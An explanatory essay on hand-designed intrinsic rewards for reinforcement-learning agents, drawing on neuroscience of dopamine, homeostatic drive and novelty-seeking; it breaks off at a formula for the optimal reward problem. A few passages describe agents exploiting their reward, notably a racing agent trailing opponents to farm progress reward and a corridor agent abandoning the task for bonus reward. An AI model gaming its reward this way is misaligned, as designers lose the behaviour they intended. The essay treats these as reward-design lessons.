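# Hand-designed intrinsic rewards for artificial agents: novelty, agency and pain

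## What is an intrinsic reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent does something, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward usually measures how well the agent does a job the designer wants done, such as by counting points in a game or metres a robot has walked. An intrinsic reward is an extra reward that comes from the agent's own experience or internal state. Designers add it in the hope that it will help with many jobs rather than just one. Many of the ideas for intrinsic rewards come from animals, which explore unfamiliar places, play with objects they can move and avoid injury without a trainer giving them food.

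The term comes from psychology. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), trace it to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked at mechanical puzzles for hours without any external reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave learning programs a form of curiosity in the early 1990s. In an earlier paper also titled *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Chentanez, Barto and Singh wanted agents to use intrinsic rewards to build up reusable skills before being given a particular problem.

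### The parts of the problem

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes a state, which is the information it has about its situation, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, and the agent learns by changing this policy. Many experiments use a gridworld, a small simulated board on which the agent moves one cell at a time, sometimes around walls or objects. The state may be little more than the agent's coordinates, so a researcher can often work out the best behaviour exactly and see where an agent falls short of it.

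What the agent tries to maximise is a total over the future, the return, and not the next reward alone. Most work discounts later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. This estimate is useful because rewards often come late. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a rise in predicted return can itself act as a reward, so the agent can learn before it reaches its final goal.

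There are many algorithms for turning rewards into a better policy. The one that recurs in later experiments is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between two phases. It runs the current policy for a while and records what happened, then uses the record to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and the others less likely. The danger is overreacting to one batch of experience. PPO therefore computes the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

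min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ),

where Â, the advantage, estimates how much better the action was than the policy's usual result in that state. The clip removes any gain from pushing ρ outside the interval. If ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action half the time, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the new policy chooses it 60% of the time. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) counts PPO among the most popular algorithms of its kind, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as the point of departure for training language models.

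None of this depends on where the reward comes from. PPO optimizes a reward for winning at chess in the same way as a reward for bumping into walls.

### A corridor with one reward

Suppose an agent starts in the leftmost cell of a corridor of eleven cells. It can step left or right, but a step left from the first cell leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the rightmost cell, ten steps away, and 0 for every other step. Each attempt, or episode, ends at the goal or after ten steps.

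A new agent has no reason to prefer either direction, so suppose it chooses at random. It reaches the goal in time only if it moves right ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. In every other episode, all rewards are 0 and the value estimates don't change, whether the agent got nine cells along or never left the first cell. With twenty steps to the goal and a limit of twenty steps, the probability drops to about one in a million.

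Lifting the time limit helps a good deal here. A random walker needs 110 steps on average to cover the ten-step corridor and 420 to cover the twenty-step one. These averages are low because a wrong move sets the agent back only one cell. If every step left sent it back to the start, the averages would be 2,046 steps and about 2.1 million. Many real tasks are more like this second case, such as when a robot drops a cup and has to begin again.

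If the agent also receives 0.1 the first time it enters each cell in an episode, other than the starting cell, half of all episodes begin with a reward, because half of all first moves go right. The agent soon comes to prefer stepping right from the first cell. It then reaches the second cell more often, where another step right gives another 0.1, and the preference spreads cell by cell until the agent routinely reaches the far end of the corridor. The reward of 1 starts to enter its estimates regularly only at this stage. The bonus could then be removed and the agent would still have good reason to walk right, because with γ = 0.9 the task alone gives the first cell a value of about 0.39, rising to 1 in the cell next to the goal.

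### Combining the two rewards

Designers usually write the mixture as a weighted sum:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The task reward, r_task, is given for doing the task itself, and much of the literature calls it the extrinsic reward. The weight β sets how much task reward the agent will give up for one more unit of intrinsic reward. In the corridor, r_task is 1 at the goal, r_intrinsic is 1 on each first visit, and β is 0.1.

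A small change to the corridor shows how too large a β can draw the agent away from the goal. A one-way door beside the starting cell now leads to a second corridor of thirty empty cells, and each episode allows thirty steps. Leaving discounting aside, walking to the goal earns 1 + 10β and ends the episode, while walking down the empty corridor earns 30β. The totals are equal at β = 0.05. With β = 0.02, the goal earns 1.2 and the empty corridor 0.6, so an agent that has learned the best policy does the task. With β = 0.1, which worked well before, the goal earns 2 and the empty corridor 3, so an agent that has learned the best policy goes through the door every time.

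In *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005), Barto and Şimşek argue that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, so the agent may neglect the task to pursue the intrinsic goal. They suggest making the intrinsic reward transient, so that the agent eventually faces the original problem again, or giving the agent a developmental phase with only intrinsic reward and then a mature phase with only task reward. They tested a reward that shrinks by itself in a simulated playroom of five by five cells, with a light switch, a ball, a bell and a toy monkey. The agent was rewarded in proportion to its errors in predicting striking events, such as a change of light or sound. As it practised an event, its predictions improved, the reward for that event fell, and the agent moved on to another.

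β should not always be small. Singh and colleagues built a gridworld of three short dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the agent could see it only when standing on the same cell. One part of the reward was for eating. The other was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so it was larger for actions the agent had not taken there recently. The researchers then searched for the weights on the two parts that led the agent to eat the most worms in a lifetime of 10,000 steps, which is an instance of the optimal reward problem.

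| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken lately | Mean worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a learned model of its world, and the model kept predicting food where the agent had found it before, so the agent got stuck. The best mixture gave the exploratory term nearly seven times the weight of the task term. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so this mixture is equivalent to β ≈ 6.7 in the formula above. The result depends heavily on the set-up. The food moves after every meal, so exploration is useful for the agent's whole life, whereas in the first corridor it stops being useful once the agent has found the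 goal. The right β depends on the task, the agent's limitations and the units chosen for each reward.

### What makes a reward intrinsic?

Researchers mostly agree on examples of intrinsic rewards, especially curiosity, but have had more trouble defining the term. The obvious definition is that a reward is intrinsic if it arises inside the agent and extrinsic if it comes from outside. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning draws the agent and the environment as separate boxes and puts the critic, the component that sends out rewards, in the environment, so by this definition every reward is extrinsic.

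Barto and Şimşek redraw the diagram. They argue that the agent is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and that everything else, including most of the body, is its environment. They split this environment into an external part beyond the skin and an internal part within it, and place the critic in the internal part. An animal's brain monitors outside events along with blood sugar, temperature and memories, and produces the reward signal from all of these. A pat on the head, for example, becomes a reward signal only after the nervous system has registered and evaluated it. Likewise, when a robot drops the can into the bin, a piece of software assigns a reward of +1.

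In Barto's view, an organism generates all of its own reward signals, so being "made inside" doesn't distinguish intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones. The source of the information doesn't distinguish them either. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the signal for food depends on how full the animal already is, and the signal for curiosity depends on outside events that the animal failed to predict.

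Barto and colleagues also reject the idea that intrinsic rewards are learned, meaning that they start out neutral and become attractive through association with food or safety. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn such an association. Singh and colleagues add that learned rewards lose their appeal unless the original reward keeps following them, whereas the opportunity to explore stays appealing. That makes curiosity a primary reinforcer, something an animal finds rewarding or punishing without having learned to.

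Barto and Şimşek's own definition depends on what the reward is for. An extrinsic reward comes from a function written for a specific problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching lifts. An intrinsic reward comes from a function meant to help with a wide class of problems. An engineer can apply this definition fairly easily by asking whether the function would need rewriting if the task changed. But the definition is weakened by its reliance on the designer's intention and on how wide a class the designer had in mind. For example, a bonus for entering new cells doesn't depend on which corridor the agent is in, but it still assumes that new cells are safe to enter.

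Five years later, Singh and colleagues gave up on drawing a sharp boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They compare rewards by how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success. Eating has a short and dependable link to survival and reproduction, while the link from childhood play is long and uncertain. Even sex only predicts having descendants, so strictly speaking, every reward that evolution built in is a proxy for evolutionary success. The rewards people call intrinsic are at the indirect end of this continuum. Barto compares the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards to the one between basic and applied research, which is clear enough in general but hard to find in a single experiment taken out of context. For an artificial agent, the designer's goal takes the place of evolutionary success.

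The last two accounts both class curiosity as intrinsic, since a behaviour that helps with many problems seldom has a direct link to any one of them, but they differ on pain. The continuum puts pain near the extrinsic end, next to hunger, because avoiding injury bears so directly on survival. Yet a penalty for damage is about as independent of the problem as a reward can be, because a robot should keep its arm intact whether it is stacking boxes or pouring tea. Independence of the problem is the more practical test for someone building an agent, and novelty, agency and pain all pass it despite their very different origins. Novelty rewards the agent for states or outcomes that it has seldom met or cannot yet predict. Agency rewards it for having control over what happens next, which researchers often measure as empowerment, the amount of information, in bits, that its actions can convey to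 its own later observations. Pain here means a penalty for actual or imminent damage, which requires a way to detect damage but no assumption that the agent feels anything.

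## What does the brain treat as good or bad without learning?

Curiosity is only one candidate for the list of primary reinforcers. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, gives several dozen others and estimates that there may be about 100 in all, each with its own genetic basis. A selection shows how varied they are:

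| Stimulus or event | Effect, and function where Rolls suggests one |
|---|---|
| Salt taste | Reward when the animal lacks salt |
| Sweet taste | Reward when the animal lacks energy |
| Bitter taste | Punisher; may indicate poison |
| Pain | Punisher |
| Temperature | Reward if it helps keep the body at its normal temperature, otherwise punisher |
| Warning call | Punisher |
| Flowers | Reward; may indicate fruit later in the season |
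| Novel stimuli | Reward; encourages animals to investigate what their surroundings offer |
| Control over actions | Reward |
| Solving an intellectual problem | Reward; the practice might be useful |

The figure of 100 is rough, and Rolls (2025) repeats it just as tentatively in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. It also depends on how the entries are divided, since sour and bitter tastes have separate entries while every kind of pain shares one. Some entries have better evidence than others. Hardly anyone doubts that pain is punishing without training, but the idea that people like flowers because they are a sign of fruit to come is a guess, and Rolls puts a question mark after it.

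The value of an unlearned reward can vary from hour to hour. Salt attracts an animal that lacks it, and a warm rock is pleasant on a cold morning but unpleasant at noon. Experience also changes the value of an innate reward. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, cites addictive drugs, which produce euphoria in nearly everyone but change in value as a person keeps taking them. Rigoli still finds the word "innate" useful, because experience can raise or lower the value of food or pain but is unlikely to erase it.

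### Where reward comes from and what dopamine does with it

Some innate responses don't involve reward. When a hand touches a hot pan, circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem pull it back. Rolls puts such reflexes at the bottom of a hierarchy of five routes from stimulus to action, with deliberate reasoning at the top. A reflex fixes the response in advance, whereas a reward or punisher lets an animal learn almost any action it is capable of, such as pressing a lever, to get sugar or avoid a shock. Evolution then only has to determine which outcomes are rewarding or punishing, because the animal can learn how to act on them.

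How much an outcome matters often depends on the state of the body. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps to monitor that state. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how this works for energy. One part of the hypothalamus responds to leptin, insulin and ghrelin, hormones whose levels in the blood reflect stored fat, available carbohydrate and hunger, respectively. Orexin neurons, also in the hypothalamus, respond to the same metabolic conditions and connect to the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, where they excite neurons that release dopamine. These dopamine neurons also have receptors for all three hormones. Ghrelin increases the neurons' activity, while leptin and insulin reduce it.

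Many people think of dopamine as the brain's reward, but the leading theory gives it a different role. According to this theory, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received, V(s) is the value the animal had estimated for its previous state, V(s′) is the value of the new state, and γ is the discount factor from before. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a squirt of juice worth 1, with no discounting. At first the monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives δ = 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The monkey can't predict when the light will appear, so the light now gives δ = 1, and the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the experimenter withholds the juice, δ is −1.

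Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported this pattern in macaques in 1997. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, did not change their firing after a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. If a reward comes late, the activity of dopamine neurons dips when the reward was due and rises when it arrives, according to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*.

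The juice is as rewarding on the hundredth trial as on the first, even though the dopamine neurons have stopped responding to it. In the formula, r is an input, so something else has to determine that juice is worth 1 and bitter water is worth less than 0. The prediction error then spreads that value to the cues and actions that came before. In this theory, dopamine neurons compare the reward received with the reward predicted, but they don't determine what counts as a reward. *Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, notes that some researchers have called these neurons a "reward retina", a name that doesn't quite fit the theory because it implies that they detect reward as the eye detects light. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases a general account of the brain on a similar division, between a part that learns and a part that supplies innate reactions.

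There is good causal evidence that dopamine drives learning. Once a rat knows that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue that appears alongside the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. This effect is called blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons, which had been genetically modified to be sensitive to light. The artificial burst of activity was enough to make the rats learn about the second cue. Other experimenters found that briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

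Researchers are less certain about what dopamine neurons signal than they were in 1997. Dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the basic formula doesn't predict, although a modified value function can account for it. Other findings are harder to explain. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release in rats that first learned to predict one neutral cue from another and only later learned that a cue predicted reward. Dopamine release tracked prediction errors in both stages, including the first, which involved no reward. If dopamine signals surprise about neutral cues as well as about food, a burst of dopamine is weak evidence that an animal finds something rewarding.

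### Drive reduction

Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. This is convenient in a laboratory, but it can't explain why an animal works for food, since "because food is rewarding" would only repeat the observation. Keramati and Gutkin point out this circularity and try to avoid it by defining reward in terms of the body.

Their starting point is drive reduction, a theory that the psychologist Clark Hull proposed in 1943 and that dominated the study of motivation into the 1950s. In Hull's theory a bodily need, such as a lack of water, creates a drive, and whatever reduces the drive is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin make this precise. They describe the animal's internal state H by a list of variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as blood glucose and body temperature, each with a preferred level or set point, s₁, s₂ and so on. The drive is the distance between the two:

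D(H) = ( |s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how strongly large deviations count compared with small ones. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, D is the straight-line distance. An animal that is one unit short of food and three units short of water has a drive of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16.

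| | Hunger deficit | Thirst deficit | Distance to set point | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | |
| After one unit of water | 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.93 |
| After one unit of food | 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.16 |

Water is worth almost six times as much as food to this animal, though nobody assigned a value to either. Needs also compete in the model. If the hunger deficit were 3 instead of 1, the same unit of water would be worth only 0.64, because thirst would make up less of the total distance. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. Consuming too much produces a negative reward. An animal that is one unit short of water and drinks three ends up two units over, for a reward of −1.

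If drive is the straight-line distance from the set point and thirst is the only need, every unit of water is worth exactly 1 until the animal reaches its set point, however thirsty it was. But real animals work harder for food when they are hungrier, so Keramati and Gutkin require n to be larger than m, and both to be larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single deficit is its square, so for an animal with a deficit of 3, the first unit of water is worth 5 and the last is worth 1.

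Because reward is a difference between two levels of drive, an animal could in principle make itself cold to get the reward of warming up. Discounting makes the total reward for this negative. Suppose a detour raises the drive by 1 now and lowers it by 1 ten steps later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total is −1 + 0.9¹⁰, or about −0.65. With γ = 1 it is 0, so an animal that didn't discount would have no reason to prefer a stable body to one that swung between extremes and came back. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result that when γ is below 1, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes discounted deviation from the set point. This is part of the formula's appeal to researchers who build artificial agents with internal needs.

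The learning component also helps explain why animals act before any need exists, which was a problem for Hull's theory. In one experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Warming up early moves the body away from its set point at first, but it reduces the total deviation over the following hours when the alcohol follows. A simulated agent using the homeostatic reward learns to do the same.

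Hull's theory had a harder time explaining evidence that what rewards an animal can differ from what its body needs. Animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no energy. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals switched to it, then slowed down as their thirst eased. For the other group, it delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, and these animals never switched to it, even though the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. Further tests showed that the total amount of water received, by either route, determined when animals stopped seeking it.

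Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that the brain estimates a drink's benefit to the body from its taste and texture, and calculates reward from that estimate without waiting for the actual effect. Water through a tube has no taste, so its estimated benefit is zero, while saccharin tastes as if it contained energy. The explanation is plausible, particularly because dopamine neurons respond to food immediately, before digestion. But it changes what is innate under the theory. Keramati and Gutkin allow that animals may be born liking sweetness, a preference that evolution favoured for the energy it brought, or may learn what each taste does for them.

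They make a larger concession to explain overeating. They add a term, T, to the reward for very palatable food, and T stays positive even when the animal has all the energy it needs. With this term, a simulated agent settles at a level above its set point, as overweight animals and people do. The theory then includes rewards that don't reduce a drive. Juechems and Summerfield, who are sympathetic to drive reduction, also accept that such rewards exist, and give the example of people taking an extra bite of dessert when they are full.

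It is also unclear how directly the body's current state sets the value of food. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and some of them then ate their fill. When the rats got the lever back but it no longer produced food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They slowed down only in a version where pressing still produced food, which let them experience eating it on a full stomach. A brain that just applied the formula to its current state would have lowered the value of food straight away. However, Dudhabhate and Costa cite work in which dopamine responses to a particular food fell as soon as the animal had had enough of it. The formula may describe the reward an animal gets from food more accurately than the reward it expects beforehand.

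### Are novelty, control and relief rewarding in themselves?

Drive reduction explains Harlow's puzzle-solving monkeys poorly, because no bodily variable was returning to its set point. The obvious alternative is that some experiences that meet no bodily need are also primary reinforcers. To show this, an experimenter has to rule out two other explanations. The animal may seek novelty as a means to something else, such as food it hopes to find, or it may have learned to value novelty for its own sake because novelty came before good things in the past.

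An experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli describes, demonstrates learned value of this second kind. Rats learned that a cue predicted sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water repellent by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They no longer wanted the sugar water, so they must have wanted the cue itself. This doesn't refute Singh and colleagues' point that learned rewards fade, since the rats might have lost interest eventually, but it shows that a learned reward can outlast the value of whatever it was learned from.

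#### Novelty

In one experiment, monkeys could look at a familiar object for the chance to see a novel one. Many neurons in the zona incerta, a small region deep in the brain, became active when the monkeys could expect a novel object, and fired in bursts just before the monkeys moved their eyes to get it. Weak electrical stimulation of the region made these eye movements easier, and inactivating it reduced the monkeys' pursuit of novelty. The pathway that carries information about expected reward to dopamine neurons was relatively inactive. *Seeking motivation and reward* describes a related circuit that runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta to the brainstem. Raising or lowering activity in this circuit raises or lowers the more intense kinds of information seeking. This suggests that the drive to seek novelty has its own source in the brain and isn't simply based on a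 prediction of food or drink.

Dopamine is probably involved in the brain's response to novelty. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* summarises studies in which dopamine neurons responded to novel stimuli that no reward followed, then stopped responding as the stimuli became familiar. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that the model that best predicted people's choices gave unfamiliar pictures a higher starting value, and that this bonus correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which also responds to reward. The higher starting value could mean that people like novelty or, equally, that they expect an unfamiliar picture to pay well.

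The most informative human experiment at least partly separates these two possibilities. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people move through a network of 61 images by choosing one of three disks below each image. A path of six images led to a prize. Some wrong choices led to traps that sent the participant back to the start of the path. At the fourth image, one disk led into a group of 50 images. Each of these had one disk that led back to the path, but most choices brought up another of the 50 at random. The group contained no prizes and very little to learn, much like a television showing static.

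Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew the prizes were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network led almost everyone to the same place every time, and the researchers chose at random which prize was there. Participants who found the 4-franc prize on the first round therefore knew there was nothing better to look for, while those who found the 2-franc prize had good reason to keep searching.

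The 57 people in the analysis behaved partly as if they were searching for money. The lower their first prize, the longer they explored afterwards and the more time they spent among the random images. But some people in the 4-franc group kept visiting the random images too. The 2-franc group also searched for as long in the last round as in the second, whereas an agent seeking only information would have lost interest in the random part as there was less left to learn there. Poor memory doesn't explain this very well, because 30 of the 57 could later draw the entire path from the traps to the image before the prize. A simulated agent that sought novelty reproduced the main patterns, although the researchers had fitted it to the same data.

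The behaviour of the 4-franc group is the best evidence here that novelty is attractive for its own sake, but it comes from only some of 17 people, a few of whom may have doubted what the experimenters told them about the prizes. For the others, the hope of a larger prize remains part of the explanation. *Novelty is not surprise* also found that novelty-seeking explained people's choices better than the alternatives. But according to the same paper, when people know that a reward exists and don't know where, trying the places they have visited least is a sensible way to look for it. Learned value also plays a part. In *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, monkeys looked at cues that showed whether a reward was coming, although looking didn't change what they received. They did so partly to reduce their uncertainty and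 partly because the cues had become attractive through their association with reward. Even so, Rigoli concludes from studies of very young children that curiosity and an interest in surprise are probably innate.

#### Control

Rolls lists control over one's actions as a reward but doesn't suggest a function for it. Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado tested the idea in 2011 with a game played in a brain scanner. On each trial, a symbol showed whether the participant or the computer would choose between two keys. Choosing didn't improve the chance of winning, but participants still liked the symbol for choice more, and it produced more activity in the ventral striatum.

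This shows that people value the chance to choose even when it brings no extra money, but not that they were born valuing it. Outside the laboratory, people who choose for themselves usually get something closer to what they want, and a lifetime of this could make choice attractive in the same way the cue became attractive to Parkinson's rats. The participants may also have hoped to find a winning pattern in the keys, in which case choosing was a means to money. The evidence that control is a primary reinforcer is weaker than the evidence for the other cases discussed here.

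#### Relief from pain

Pain is one of the clearest primary punishers. Rolls describes relief as the emotional state that follows when a punisher ends or fails to arrive. In 2012 Edita Navratilova and colleagues tested whether relief is rewarding enough to change behaviour. They made a small surgical cut in one hind paw of some rats. Later the rats spent time in one chamber after an injection that numbed the nerve from the paw, and in another after an injection of salt water. When free to move between the chambers, the injured rats preferred the one where the pain had stopped. Uninjured rats showed no such preference, so the numbing drug wasn't pleasant in itself. Relief also increased dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and blocking dopamine there removed the preference.

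The rats learned to prefer the chamber, but it is hard to see how they could have learned to want the pain to stop. Relief may not need its own place on the list, though. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, any return towards a set point is rewarding, so if damage counts as a deviation, relief is rewarding too. A single innate evaluation, that pain is bad, would then be enough to explain both why animals avoid injury and why they are drawn to whatever ends the pain.

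### The reward paradox

A learning agent playing a video game receives its points from the program. Juechems and Summerfield point out that animals receive no such score. An animal that bites into an apple gets only observations, its taste, smell and texture, and has to infer from them that the apple was good. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns from rewards that come from outside, but in a living creature every reward has to come from within. Juechems and Summerfield call this the reward paradox.

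Barto and Şimşek's redrawn diagram, which includes the body in the learner's environment, shows where the reward signal comes from, but not how the brain assigns a number to an apple. One answer is that evolution built this in. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for hunger and fatigue, but doubt that it covers everything people value. A hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and very little to a committed vegetarian. Moods and moral convictions don't fit easily into the learner's "environment", and evolution can't have built in a reaction to hamburgers in particular.

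They propose instead that people acquire new set points. Someone may come to represent a desired level of financial security or professional standing in the same way that the brain represents a desired level of water. As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward is the reduction in distance to that level. A student can adopt the goal of becoming a lawyer without comparing the total future reward of every possible career. She finds it satisfying to get nearer to that goal, by studying for exams and then applying to law school.

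Taxi drivers often stop work once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. This is easier to explain if they are aiming for a target than if they are maximising income. Juechems and colleagues also tested the idea with a game in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. On each turn they chose between offers of different numbers of the two animals, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. People's choices reflected both the size of each offer and the current imbalance. One region at the front of the brain tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals, and another tracked the imbalance itself.

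The brain activity is suggestive, but people would have behaved the same way without any set point. The game paid them for balance, so someone who cared only about money would also have bought whichever animal they lacked. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that turning both animals into money limits the conclusions one can draw.

The proposal also raises the question of where goals come from. If reward is progress towards a goal, it would be circular to say that people choose their goals for the reward. The set point for water is presumably innate, but people have to acquire the wish to be a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people may derive complicated goals from simpler needs, or pick them up from friends and advertising, but say they don't know how the brain does this. Rigoli's partial answer is that people can learn to value a cue that came before food, and can also adopt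 an aim from someone they observe. Rigoli argues that this kind of imitation would have made cooperation easier. These processes explain how an outcome becomes attractive, but not what level of wealth or status will satisfy a person.

All this makes it doubtful that the brain has a reward function in the engineer's sense, meaning a rule, separate from the learner, that gives each situation one number and stays the same while the agent learns. Rigoli keeps the term but argues that learning adds new entries to the function. Juechems and Summerfield object to the single number because an animal has to balance several needs at once. In their model, an animal that is three units short of both food and water should prefer one unit of each to two units of food. The first choice reduces the distance to its target state from 4.24 to 2.83, and the second reduces it only to 3.16. Consistent with this,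 early experiments found that animals valued a cue for both food and water more than a cue for just one of them. Yet the model combines the needs into one number before any learning, and some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, respond to the value of a drink regardless of which drink it is. The brain could easily track separate needs and also compare them on a common scale. Some recent theories of dopamine propose several value functions running in parallel.

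The free-energy theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does without reward altogether. It holds that an organism acts to avoid surprising states, meaning states in which creatures of its kind are seldom found, such as a fish being out of water. Keramati and Gutkin show that minimising surprise and collecting homeostatic reward can be mathematically equivalent. If the probability p(H) of finding an animal in internal state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), then its surprise, −ln p(H), equals the drive D(H) plus a constant. Reducing one reduces the other by the same amount, so an animal that minimises surprise and an animal that collects homeostatic reward could behave identically. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find out whether the brain computes a reward and passes it on to a separate learning system, and the dopamine recordings so far do not settle this.

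## How do designers choose the inputs to a reward?

A designer writes an artificial agent's reward function. At every step, the function turns a few measurements, such as the distance to a goal or the force on a gripper, into one number. These measurements are called reward features. The designer decides what to measure, whether each feature counts for or against the agent, how much it counts, and how to combine the features. The designer then trains an agent, watches what it does, and either changes the reward or stops.

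### From measurements to one number

The simplest choice is to measure only success. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, gives the example of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. Even here, the designers had to decide how to measure a win, because in rare cases the same game has different results under different Go rule sets.

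Rewarding only success makes learning slow, for the reason the corridor example showed, so designers usually add measures of progress. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, learned from a weighted sum of several signals in the game. When its developers based an agent's reward only on wins and losses, it learned about ten times more slowly. But rewarding progress can teach unwanted behavior. Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo earned reward for its speed around the track and lost some for leaving the track or hitting a wall. It learned to follow fast opponents because it could keep collecting the progress reward without risking a crash by overtaking. The developers had to add a reward for passing.

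Whether a designer rewards or penalises a feature can affect how quickly an agent learns, even when the best behaviour stays the same. For example, a designer can get an agent to walk to the end of a corridor by rewarding it for arriving or by penalising it for every step. Suppose all the agent's estimates start at 0. If only the goal is rewarded, every action looks equally good until the agent stumbles on the goal. If every step is penalised by 1, any action the agent has tried soon looks worse than one it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A step penalty therefore produces some of the effect of a novelty bonus without measuring novelty. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) cites a 1993 proof that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states under a goal reward, but only with its square under a step penalty. In the paper's own 60-cell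 corridor, the step penalty also made the best action easier to identify, because the gap in value between it and the next best was 0.0485, compared with 0.0024 under the goal reward.

Weights are harder to get right. In the same corridor, Sowerby and colleagues put a subgoal in every third cell. An ordinary step gave a reward of −1, reaching a subgoal gave −0.7, and reaching the goal gave +1. The agent learned more slowly than it did with no subgoals. It learned faster when the subgoal rewards rose towards the goal, but the researchers found those values with a program that was given the right policy. They also generated about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and some lava. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the intended route the best one.

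Designers usually extend the weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward to all their features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

A weighted sum of features is easy to write and adjust, but if the features are speed and damage, enough speed makes up for any amount of damage. In Keramati and Gutkin's drive, by contrast, the value of meeting one need depends on the others.

### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

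Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers often benefit from permanently rewarding a limited agent for things other than their goal. An agent with a short life may not have time to discover what leads to the goal. One that can't remember where it has looked will search the same place again, and one that can plan only three moves ahead won't be influenced by a reward five moves away. In all these cases, a different reward can lead the agent to do things that serve the goal but that it couldn't have worked out from the goal alone.

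Singh and colleagues make this precise as the optimal reward problem:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[ F(h) ]

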